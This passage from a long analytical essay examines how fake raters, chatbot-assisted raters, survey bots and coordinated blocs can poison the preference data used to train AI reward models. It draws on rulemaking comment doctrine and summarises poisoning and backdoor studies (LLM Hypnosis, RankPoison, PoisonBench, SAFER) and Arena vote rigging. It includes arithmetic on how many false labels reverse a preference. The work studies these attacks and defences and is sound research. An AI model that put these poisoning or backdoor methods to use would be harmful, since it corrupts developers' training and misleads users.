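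Her main proposal is less vulnerable to fake comments, because the count would only start an inquiry. Fake comments might lead an agency to spend some time and money on an unnecessary poll, but they would not lead it to adopt the wrong rule. An attacker could still waste an agency's resources or delay a rule by provoking one inquiry after another.

The disagreement continued when the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) considered the subject. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age*, some participants wanted to discourage mass campaigns because rulemaking is not a plebiscite. Others thought campaigns could help agencies learn about public values or predict how well people would comply with a rule. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) takes no position on how much weight,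 if any, agencies should give to the number of comments.

### Machine-written reasons

Seven scholars, including Steven Balla, researched the issue for the Conference and concluded in 2022 that mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments were not a crisis for the regulatory state. They knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm, either in particular rulemakings or to the system overall. This is roughly what would be expected if agencies weigh arguments rather than count comments, since inflating the number of comments then has less effect on their decisions. But the scholars reached this conclusion before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

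The software used in 2017 could copy a sentence or swap words in a template, but a new argument usually required a person who knew something about the subject. A language model can write thousands of comments that each make a different, plausible point. Many of the points will be wrong or trivial, but someone has to read them to find out. An attacker can therefore waste the agency's time instead of trying to inflate the number of comments on one side.

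The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) reports that one agency used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. At ten minutes each, one official would need 5,000 hours to read those 30,000 comments, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If a campaign had used a language model to give all 300,000 comments different content, reading them would take 25 years. The document also notes that AI can help people who are new to the process draft comments, and its warnings are mainly about the combination of mass and computer-generated comments.

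An agency that weighs arguments rather than counting comments need not reject a comment because software wrote it, since the comment may still be correct. The Regulatory Review notes that some participants in the Conference's debate thought automated comments could help by finding broken links and incorrect legal citations in proposed rules.

Agencies can ignore a commenter's identity when they can check the argument themselves, but not when they have to take the commenter's word. Suppose a comment says, "I run a dairy with 60 cows, and this rule would cost me $40,000." Its value depends on whether the farm exists, and a language model can invent a thousand such farms. More generally, ACUS says that false attribution reduces a comment's value most when the commenter claims knowledge of a particular situation.

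Agencies have also begun to automate their own work in rulemaking. CDO Council (2021), the federal government's council of chief data officers, reported on a pilot of language-processing software to help analyse comments. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, writes that agencies could now use AI throughout the rulemaking process and that some recently have. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling says that agencies are using AI to write regulations. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she explains that agencies do not disclose which rules they drafted this way. Since AI-written text can pass undetected, people who might challenge such a rule lack the facts they need to sue.

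Using software to sort comments and draft replies could weaken the duty to respond. An official who has to write a reply to an objection must first understand it. If software drafts the replies, a complete set of them no longer shows that anyone with authority considered the objections. Using software to sort comments by topic is less worrying than using it to decide which ones are significant. An official can still read everything on a topic, but may never see an objection that the software marks as insignificant. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

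The Administrative Conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants on processing public comments (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). In October it asked the public how agencies should process them.

### Applying the doctrine to AI feedback

Weighing arguments rather than counting comments works in rulemaking because comments can give reasons, officials have to answer the significant ones, and courts can check that they did. A bare preference label contains no reason. Mendelson thought an agency learned only a little more from a form letter than it would from a click on a "Like" button, and a preference label is more like the click than the letter.

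Some feedback to AI developers does contain reasons, and the doctrine applies well to it. Suppose a developer proposes a rule that its model must never state a dose for any medicine and must refer the user to a pharmacist instead. A campaign sends 20,000 copies of a letter supporting the rule. One person objects that if the model refuses to give a dose, a parent whose child has a fever at night, when pharmacies are closed, may guess it.

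The developer can apply the *Home Box Office* test. If the objection is true, it is relevant, because the purpose of the rule is to prevent harm. Accepting it would require a change to the rule, perhaps an exception for standard doses of common over-the-counter medicines. The developer can also investigate the basis for the objection by finding out how often people ask such questions at night and how often the model gets the dose right. It should then either add the exception or explain why the model's errors make one too dangerous. None of these steps depends on the 20,000 letters or on whether the objector used a real name. But if the objector claimed to be a nurse who had seen the model give a dangerous dose, the developer would need to reproduce the error or verify the nurse's account.

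The same approach works for critiques of individual answers. If one rater writes that a program crashes on empty input, the developer can run the program. If it crashes, that critique outweighs any number of labels preferring the faulty answer. Written rationales, such as the short justifications NVIDIA collected with its labels, can serve the same purpose when they identify a factual mistake.

Now suppose a user asks for a message of condolence, and neither of the two answers being compared contains a mistake. Answer A is short and plain, and answer B is longer and warmer. As in the earlier example, honest raters split 60 to 40 for A, and a bloc then reverses the result by adding 40 labels for B.

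An agency would treat identical letters as one argument. If the developer does the same with the labels, all 60 for A become a single submission, "A is better", and all 80 for B become another. The reward gap is then ln(1/1) = 0, however many labels the bloc adds. But the gap would also be zero if honest raters had split 99 to 1 for A, when it should be ln(99) ≈ 4.6. The method resists the attack only by discarding all the information in the labels about how widely people share each preference.

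Asking for written reasons would not solve this. One rater might write that B sounds kinder, and another that grieving people do not want to read much. Both may be right, and neither reason settles which answer the model should give. That depends partly on how many people feel each way, which is Mendelson's point about values. The doctrine therefore does not apply here, both because most labels contain no argument and because argument could not settle many of the questions raters answer.

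Developers could still borrow her idea of using numbers to start an inquiry. If user ratings suddenly shift towards longer condolence messages, the developer could select a separate group of people and ask whether they prefer longer messages before training on the ratings. A bloc of users might then cause an unnecessary survey, but its labels would not go straight into the model.

Weighing arguments also gives a lot of power to whoever does the weighing. When the FCC disregarded comments that merely took a side, it excluded millions of fake comments, but also those of every honest person who had signed a form letter, and it went ahead with its original plan. It did at least have to publish its reasons and defend them before judges, who found three of its answers inadequate. AI developers have no comparable general duty to answer the public on how their models should behave. A developer that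 weighed arguments instead of counting comments would decide for itself which objections were significant and whether its replies were good enough.

Publishing the comments alongside the replies would help outsiders see which arguments the developer had left out. But it would not oblige the developer to change anything, and fluent replies now take little effort to produce. Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions if their incentives stay the same. The risk is greater for a company whose decisions no court reviews. On questions of taste and value, where the developer has no special expertise, its staff would probably replace the public's preferences with their own and give a written reason for each.

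## How one party can pose as many raters

A preference label contains no argument for a developer to check, so its value depends on who gave it. Developers generally assume that each account belongs to a different person and that its labels reflect that person's own opinion. This assumption fails when one party controls many accounts or when many account holders let the same language model choose their labels. How easily this happens depends on the channel. A paid rater usually has to show an identity document, while almost anyone can rate a chatbot's answers or vote on a public leaderboard.

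### Paid raters and the trade in their accounts

Data vendors recruit raters through online platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, one of NVIDIA's two vendors. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering to buy, sell and rent Outlier accounts.

To open an account, a worker gives Outlier a name, address, phone number and tax details, and uploads an identity document. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, which makes a Canadian or Spanish account valuable to someone in Kenya. The registered owner passes the identity check, and someone else does the work through a service that makes their connection appear to come from a home in the owner's country. The two split the pay. One Kenyan worker told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account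 gave workers 50% of the pay.

Other people sell accounts outright. One seller asked $25 for an Indian account, and another wanted $70 for a European one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Part of this market is therefore a scam aimed at would-be workers, and the asking prices are weak evidence of how many working accounts a buyer could get.

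A contact in Kenya who offered the reporters a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of the contact's accounts. If that is true, one coordinator had controlled as many accounts as the bloc that reversed the 60–40 result in the earlier example. The coordinator apparently wanted only wages, but someone who cared which answers won could use the same accounts to push a model in a chosen direction.

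Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that the monitoring catches some offenders. The identity check alone could not catch someone using a rented account, because the person named on the account is real and may have passed the check honestly. Stricter checks also meet resistance. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, alleging among other things that Outlier's biometric verification is invasive (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

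A Business Insider investigation, quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook, then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Account sharing can also lead to an undercount of raters, because relatives in online gig work sometimes take turns on one account.

Vendors check the work as well as the worker, and those checks have also failed. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about a Scale AI project for Google. The project was supposed to employ experts, but over 11 months in 2023 and 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients required, and that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers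 to the manager's team. Some contributors Scale removed came back by disguising their location.

Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents and former workers' accounts are good evidence that spam got into Scale's system, but they don't show how much of it reached Google's models. Spam is also less dangerous than a directed attack, because someone who answers at random to get paid makes the labels noisier, whereas a bloc pushes them towards a particular result.

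A bloc that has read the raters' instruction manual can also make dishonest labels look conscientious, because it knows what reviewers look for. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reported that Business Insider found 85 Scale documents open to anyone with the link, including confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Some of the files were editable.

### Raters who ask a language model

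A rater can also use their own account but submit a chatbot's judgement instead of their own. Reading and comparing two long answers takes a person time, while a chatbot can do it in seconds. If many raters use the same chatbot, the developer receives one model's judgements despite paying for those of many people.

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and looked for chatbot use in workers' keystrokes and finished text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots summarise especially well, and the researchers cautioned that the figure might not apply to other work.

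*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites research with a more recent figure from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. In a 2024 sample, 34.3% of respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. The true share may be higher, since people who admit to it could lose work.

Both figures concern writing, so neither gives the rate for preference labels. A rater who only chooses between two answers may feel less need for help, but any help they did use would leave less evidence, because a click contains no text to analyse.

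Some raters do use AI on work for a leading developer. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that multiple OpenAI contractors had been fired for it. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) added that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts. The firings show that the audits catch some people, but we can't tell from them how many go undetected.

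Collecting several labels for each pair offers limited protection. Suppose 40% of raters use the same chatbot, and it always gives the same pair the same score. With five raters per pair, at least three will be chatbot users for about 32% of pairs. On those pairs, NVIDIA's filter would keep the chatbot's score, just as it would keep a bloc's.

Screening out inconsistent raters could give more influence to one party posing as many. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human ratings in *Position* and found that people were often inconsistent, particularly on questions of value, even with no attacker involved. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters may have had no settled opinion. A chatbot, or a group following instructions, may well be more consistent than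 an honest person thinking about a hard question, and so more likely to pass the screen.

### Software that answers surveys

Developers also collect opinions through surveys, such as OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, and an attacker may not need people to answer them. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. It passes each question to a language model, which answers as an invented person with a given age, education, income and party, and remembers its earlier answers. In most tests, Westwood used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a single general prompt of about 500 words.

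Survey companies use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. Researchers also set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of those, as a person probably would.

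The program was also easy to direct. With no special instruction, 38.3% of its invented respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. After Westwood told it to favour Republicans, 97.3% did, yet the mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents barely changed. Checking the sample's partisan balance would therefore not have exposed the manipulation.

Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to reverse the result of each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 people. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra respondents for the trailing candidate reverse it. A consultation is vulnerable in the same way on any question that splits its participants nearly evenly, but 17 fake participants would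 hardly matter where 80% agree.

Completing a survey with the program cost about $0.05, and a typical survey pays $1.50, so an attacker who got the program into a paid survey would make money from each fake respondent. Getting in is harder, because the attacker must open accounts that the survey company accepts, and the company must then select those accounts for the survey.

Westwood's experiments did not test that step. To save time, most of them also bypassed the part of the program that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% pass rate therefore shows that the program's answers were convincing, but not that it would evade a company that monitors how respondents behave. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, compared the experiment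 to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger. Litman's company sells protection against fake respondents, and one member of the Rothschild team works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Researchers dispute how many AI respondents are already in these panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint led by the Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon, examined 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. The team flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk as AI agents, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like those of traditional bots than of language models.

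*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another preprint, gives higher figures. Its team first gave people a set of AI-detection tests in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% to 41%. It was about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

Humans sometimes fail such tests too. If humans online fail at the same 2.4% rate as people in a laboratory, and every AI agent fails, a 6% failure rate means that about 3.7% of Prolific's respondents were agents. The true share is lower if people are more careless at home than in a laboratory, and higher if some agents pass the tests.

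Gordon's low figure has weaknesses too. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not let them use the tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and none of 124 that people completed. But those agents were mainstream chatbots and one that Prolific made, so the trial did not show how the tool would perform against someone trying to evade it. Gordon's team also sampled only participants with high approval ratings, which may have excluded some of the worst accounts.

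The two preprints agree that MTurk has a serious problem and that Prolific's is much smaller. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes Prolific's promise of "100% human, ID-checked participants" and warns that language models increasingly threaten such promises. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* explains that participants in closed panels build up a history over months or years, which a new fake account lacks. This gives closed panels an advantage over open websites, although a bought account would come with its history.

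Most survey fraud still seems to involve people. Litman's team took MTurk respondents with a record of poor data and showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. The respondents gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, in 96% of cases. The team then confirmed over video that suspected bots were people, and found Facebook posts trading MTurk identification numbers. In a consultation, someone who poses as an American to earn a fee distorts a count of American opinion just as a program does.

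### Ratings inside a product

Product ratings are easier to fake than paid labels because a rater needs only an ordinary user account. OpenAI used such ratings, among other signals, to train the overly flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. People tend to like praise, so honest ratings from a very large number of users could all have pushed the model toward flattery. The episode therefore does not show that a small group could have produced the same result. An attacker with an unusual aim would not have honest users' ratings pushing the model in the same direction.

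In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with an unusual aim could change a model through feedback. The user could write prompts and rate answers but could not write the answers, and so could reward only what the model produced. However, the user could word a prompt so that the model sometimes gave a false statement, then reward that statement whenever it appeared. Training on those ratings made the model more likely to repeat the falsehood even when asked ordinary questions.

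The experiment used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of the ratings, and the rest came from a public dataset. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. The model chose the false description of the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine benchmarks would probably not have revealed the attack.

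The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked an open question, such as what a wag is, without offering the false answer as a choice. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile, the model answered as it had before training. When 5,000 of 10,000 were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. A few hundred hostile ratings could make the model pick a false claim from a list, but not state it unprompted.

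Insecure code was easier to plant. The attacker rewarded code that skips the check that a website is genuine. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile, the flaw appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The insecure code is the more worrying result for developers, because it still works and a user may not notice the missing check.

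In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still raised the share of false multiple-choice answers from 34% to 73%. The researchers think ordinary ratings do little to cancel consistent hostile ratings on one subject because most of them concern other subjects.

Their main training method, KTO, learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also tried DPO, which learns from pairs. They describe its results as comparable, but its effect appears much weaker, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

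These experiments were done in a laboratory on small models, and every hostile rating went straight into training. The same prompting trick made GPT-5, a far stronger model, produce the false statement in 43% of trials, but the team did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. A real product may filter the ratings, use only a sample of them or give them little weight. It could also limit how many ratings from each account enter training. One person could submit 200 ratings in an afternoon, but with a limit of five per account, getting them all into training would take 40 accounts.

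### Votes on a leaderboard

Arena, the public leaderboard, hides which models wrote the two answers until the voter has chosen between them. A voter who wants to promote one model therefore has to recognise its answers, and researchers have trained software to do this.

An attacker who can recognise the model must still find comparisons that include it, and these are rare. When Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied the site, then called Chatbot Arena, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, it had more than 190 models, and each appeared in about 1% of comparisons. They cite an estimate that raising a model by a single rank takes more than 10,000 comparisons if it is near the bottom and more than 20,000 if it is near the top. Most of those comparisons don't include the model, but the attacker has to go through them to find the ones that do.

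The September 2026 scores allow a rough check on these numbers. On Arena's scale, if a model has n votes and wins half of them, k extra wins raise its score by about 347 × k / n points. The runner-up had 72,099 votes and trailed by two points, so it needed about 415 extra wins to tie the leader. If it appeared in 1% of comparisons, an attacker would have to go through about 41,500 comparisons to supply those wins.

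Lowering the leader's score instead would have taken fewer votes. The leader had only 27,189 votes, so about 157 extra losses would have lowered its score by two points. An attacker can therefore help one model by voting against others.

Min and colleagues extended this idea by voting in every comparison, whether or not it included the model they wanted to promote. This works because Arena calculates all the scores together. If the favoured model has often beaten model V, a vote that raises V's score also raises the favoured model's score, because its wins over V now count for more. The attacker chooses whichever vote would most help the favoured model against the model ranked one place above it.

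They tested the method in a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, rather than on the live site. Hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 honest new votes moved Microsoft's Phi-3-small up one place, while rigging moved it up 15.

The attacker in the simulation needed software that could identify every model from its answers. Gains in rank are also a poor measure of gains in quality. The same number of votes moves a model up more places where many models have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change in score can move it past several of them.

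Arena's defences at the time included checks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. Min and colleagues thought that a daily limit on votes from each internet address could stop the cruder attack, which needs tens of thousands of comparisons. A limit would be less effective against an attack that needs only hundreds, since an attacker could spread them over several days or addresses. They warned Arena in September 2024 and concluded from tests of several defences that it needed stronger ones. Anyone could still vote on the site in 2026, but a simulation based on votes up to January 2025 cannot show how well its current defences would work.

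### What attackers have actually done

None of these investigations or experiments documents a confirmed sybil attack on a frontier developer's preference data. Reporters have documented account trading, spam and unauthorised use of AI, but the people involved wanted to be paid. The attacks that changed what a model learned, or where it ranked, took place in laboratories and simulations.

Laboratory studies usually assume that an attacker has access to the workforce that supplies preference data, though gaining that access would be the hardest step in practice. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed that false preference data could make an image generator add a chosen feature to its pictures whenever a prompt contained a certain word, with success rates of up to 96.88%. They acknowledge that they assumed the attacker had this access and could not verify it.

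One version of their attack needs no false raters. The attacker contributes pairs of images for honest people to label. One image in each pair looks harmless but contains subtle changes that the reward model associates with the feature the attacker wants. Raters prefer that image for ordinary reasons, such as its quality, and unknowingly train the reward model to favour the hidden feature. Verifying raters' identities would not help, because the raters are real and their labels are honest. The developer would have to check who supplied the images.

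The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Developers seldom publish their preference data, so outsiders cannot search it for blocs the way reporters searched the net neutrality comments. Vendors see more, but a bloc working through rented accounts would look much like workers renting accounts for better pay. A vendor that caught the bloc might close its accounts for fraud without learning that the bloc had been trying to change the model.

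## How far a bloc of false raters can move a reward model

A bloc's influence on a reward model depends on its size, how closely divided honest raters are, and which pairs the bloc labels. A bloc that supplies 1% of a developer's labels may have no visible effect or may reverse what the model learns about one subject.

### The arithmetic of a bloc

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A with probability p, and a bloc that always picks B supplies a share e of all the labels. Only honest raters ever choose A, so

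observed rate for A = (1 − e) × p

In the earlier example, p was 0.6. If a bloc supplies 5% of the labels, the observed rate falls to 0.57 and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.41 to ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28. One label in twenty has removed about 30% of the gap. The order of the two answers flips once the observed rate drops below one half, which happens when

e > (2p − 1) / (2p)

For p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. If 100 honest raters split 60 to 40, then 20 false labels for the less popular response produce a tie, and those 20 are 16.7% of the 120 total labels.

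| Honest raters who prefer A | Gap without a bloc | Gap with a 5% bloc | Bloc share that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | −0.06 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.91 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.77 | 44.4% |

Blocs are most dangerous on questions of taste and value, where honest raters disagree. If one answer contains an obvious mistake that 90% of honest raters notice, a bloc needs almost as many labels as the honest raters to reverse the majority.

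Training on the reward can then magnify the change. In the ideal case described earlier, with β = 10, a model trained on the honest 60–40 split chooses A 98% of the time. A 10% bloc lowers that to 83%, and a 20% bloc to 31%. Most of the change comes as the bloc nears and passes the threshold, so a small bloc's lack of effect is weak evidence of what one twice as large would do.

Buying more labels from the same pool of raters doesn't reduce the bloc's effect. Honest raters' careless errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but a bloc with 5% of the labels keeps the observed rate at 0.57 whether there are a hundred labels or a million.

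### Aiming at one topic

A bloc's share of the whole dataset can understate its influence on a single topic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 concern medicine doses. A bloc that supplies 1,000 labels, all on doses, has 1% of the dataset but half of the labels on that topic. Honest raters would have to be unanimous to tie with it. If they split 60 to 40 against the bloc's preferred answer, the bloc needs only 334 of the 2,000 labels, or about 0.33% of the dataset, to reverse the majority.

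The developer might not notice, because only about 2 in every 100 pairs in a random sample would concern doses. Even a complete reversal on that topic would lower the reward model's overall accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack of this kind by the platform that runs the training. The platform finds the pairs on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. The platform can alter any label in the dataset, whereas a rater can falsify only their own.

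The formula also treats each pair separately, whereas a reward model generalises across pairs. False labels about doses might also distort scores on other medical questions, or honest labels on related subjects might reduce the distortion. Hillel and colleagues' experiments with product ratings suggest that this reduction is small.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested attacks on preference data since at least 2023. That year, Rando and Tramèr proposed what *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calls a universal backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word.

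*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two studies from 2024. In RankPoison, a malicious annotator reversed selected labels so that the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers, without much harm to its behaviour on other prompts. The attackers could also tie the long answers to a trigger word. PoisonBench tested many models against attacks that made them mention a particular brand or politician, or become less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appeared. The effect grew log-linearly with the amount of poisoned data. Abbas and colleagues take this to mean that a small increase in poison can cause a disproportionately large change. But if the effect follows the logarithm of the poisoned share, going from 1% to 2% adds only as much as going from 2% to 4%, so the first false labels do the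 most damage.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) tests an attack that adds new pairs instead of reversing old labels. A Google language model wrote replies that resembled the preferred answer but also mentioned a chosen target favourably or unfavourably. The researchers added pairs containing these replies to two public datasets, with 349,000 and 44,000 training pairs, and used the results to train a reward model built from FLAN-T5 XL, a general language model. Someone hired only to compare answers could not carry out this attack, because it requires writing answers.

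Random errors by careless raters provide a baseline for judging what a bloc adds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped up to half the labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, and trained two small reward models on the results. The average margin by which each model scored the preferred answer above the other halved at 16.3% false labels for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model ranks the preferred answer higher, fell by just 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were false and did not reach the level of guessing until 50% were.

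The arithmetic explains most of this. If a share f of the labels flips at random, some change from A to B and others from B to A, so

observed rate for A = p − f × (2p − 1)

With p = 0.6, randomly flipping 10% of the labels (f = 10%) lowers the rate to 0.58, whereas a bloc with 10% of the labels would lower it to 0.54. Random flips move the rate towards one half, but not past it unless they affect more than half the labels. Until then, the reward gap shrinks but keeps its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. For a 60–40 question, the formula predicts that the gap halves at f = 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures.

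Wu then tested whether a weaker reward model would select worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on unaltered labels scored the chosen answer. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than ones picked at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

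When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping those on the 30% with the largest leads left it largely intact.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a reward model's judgement on safety alone. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs, and found 32 patterns of activity related to safety inside the trained models. They used these patterns to rank the pairs by how strongly each taught the model to prefer safe answers, then reversed the labels of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models.

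Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 510, lowered the smaller model's score on a standard safety test from 92.3 to 83.1, and reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8. The larger model's score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with 0.5% reversed and to 75.1 with 5%. Reversing 5% of the labels at random changed the safety scores by no more than about a point. The targeted attack barely lowered performance on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed it.

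Wu did the most damage by altering the closest pairs, whereas Shi and colleagues altered the pairs that taught safety most clearly. Which labels matter most depends on what the attacker wants to change, and the two experiments had different aims. Wu measured the reward signal as a whole with nearly a third of the labels false, while Shi and colleagues measured one subject with at most a twentieth false.

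The safety result is the more worrying of the two because so few altered labels were enough. But Shi and colleagues could inspect the entire dataset, use a reward model already trained on it to find the most valuable labels to alter, and change any they liked. They also did not train a chatbot against the resulting reward models, so the experiment does not show how much less safe a chatbot's answers would become.

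### How many labels an attacker needs

In theoretical studies, the attacker usually has the harder task of forcing the model to adopt an entire policy. A policy is the model's rule for how likely it is to give each answer to each prompt.

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset. For both RLHF and DPO, they calculate a number of added comparisons that is enough to produce the attacker's target policy. This number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. They assume a powerful attacker who knows everything about the training and can write an answer that differs from another in exactly the way the attack requires. Their analysis also suggests that the further the target policy is from the starting model, the better DPO resists the attack compared with RLHF.

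Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who reverses existing labels. During training, each label pushes the model's settings in some direction, and the sum of these pushes is called the gradient. They prove that in a simplified form of DPO, reversing a label changes the gradient by an amount that stays the same throughout training. The attacker can therefore work out in advance which reversals would add up to the push needed to make training settle at the target policy.

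This gives a simple minimum. Let G be the total push of the honest labels away from the target policy, and m the most that one reversed label can change the gradient. Then

number of reversed labels ≥ G / m

If the developer doubles the dataset with similar honest pairs, G roughly doubles, and so does the minimum.

The team's experiments were small. In tests on real preference data, its algorithms searched for 7 reversed labels among 50, or 10 among 401. The researchers had chosen those labels and set the target to match, so a successful attack always existed. The tests show that an attacker can find an effective set of labels quickly, in well under a millisecond with the faster method on the 50-label test, but they do not show that 10 labels in 401 would be enough to reach any policy an attacker might want.

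The theoretical result that an attacker needs more labels as the dataset grows is consistent with the experiment in which 0.5% of the labels did serious harm. A fixed share is also a larger number of labels in a larger dataset. For example, 0.5% is 510 labels out of 102,000 and 50,000 out of 10 million. The experiment measured the share at only one dataset size, so it doesn't show how the number needed grows.

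Shi and colleagues also had a narrower goal. They only had to make a reward model worse at one kind of judgement, which takes fewer false labels than controlling its output for every prompt.

Nika and colleagues' main result gives a number of comparisons that is sufficient for an attack, but a cleverer attack might need fewer, so this result doesn't set a minimum either. Yang and colleagues' attack paper nevertheless cites it as showing that an attacker "needs to append numerous poisoned preference pairs". Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO, but their formula subtracts the size of the honest dataset. If the rest of the formula comes to 1,000 and the dataset has 40,000 pairs, the minimum is −39,000 comparisons, which doesn't rule out an attack of any size. They acknowledge that the minimum is meaningful only when the dataset is small or the target is far from the starting model.

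### Training methods that tolerate false labels

Some training methods try to limit the harm without identifying the false labels. One, proposed by Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being reversed by accident. It adjusts the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that such reversals cancel out on average. For a single pair, this is equivalent to correcting the observed rate:

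corrected rate = (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If honest raters prefer A 60% of the time and 10% of labels flip at random, the observed rate is 0.58. The correction gives 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which matches the honest raters' rate.

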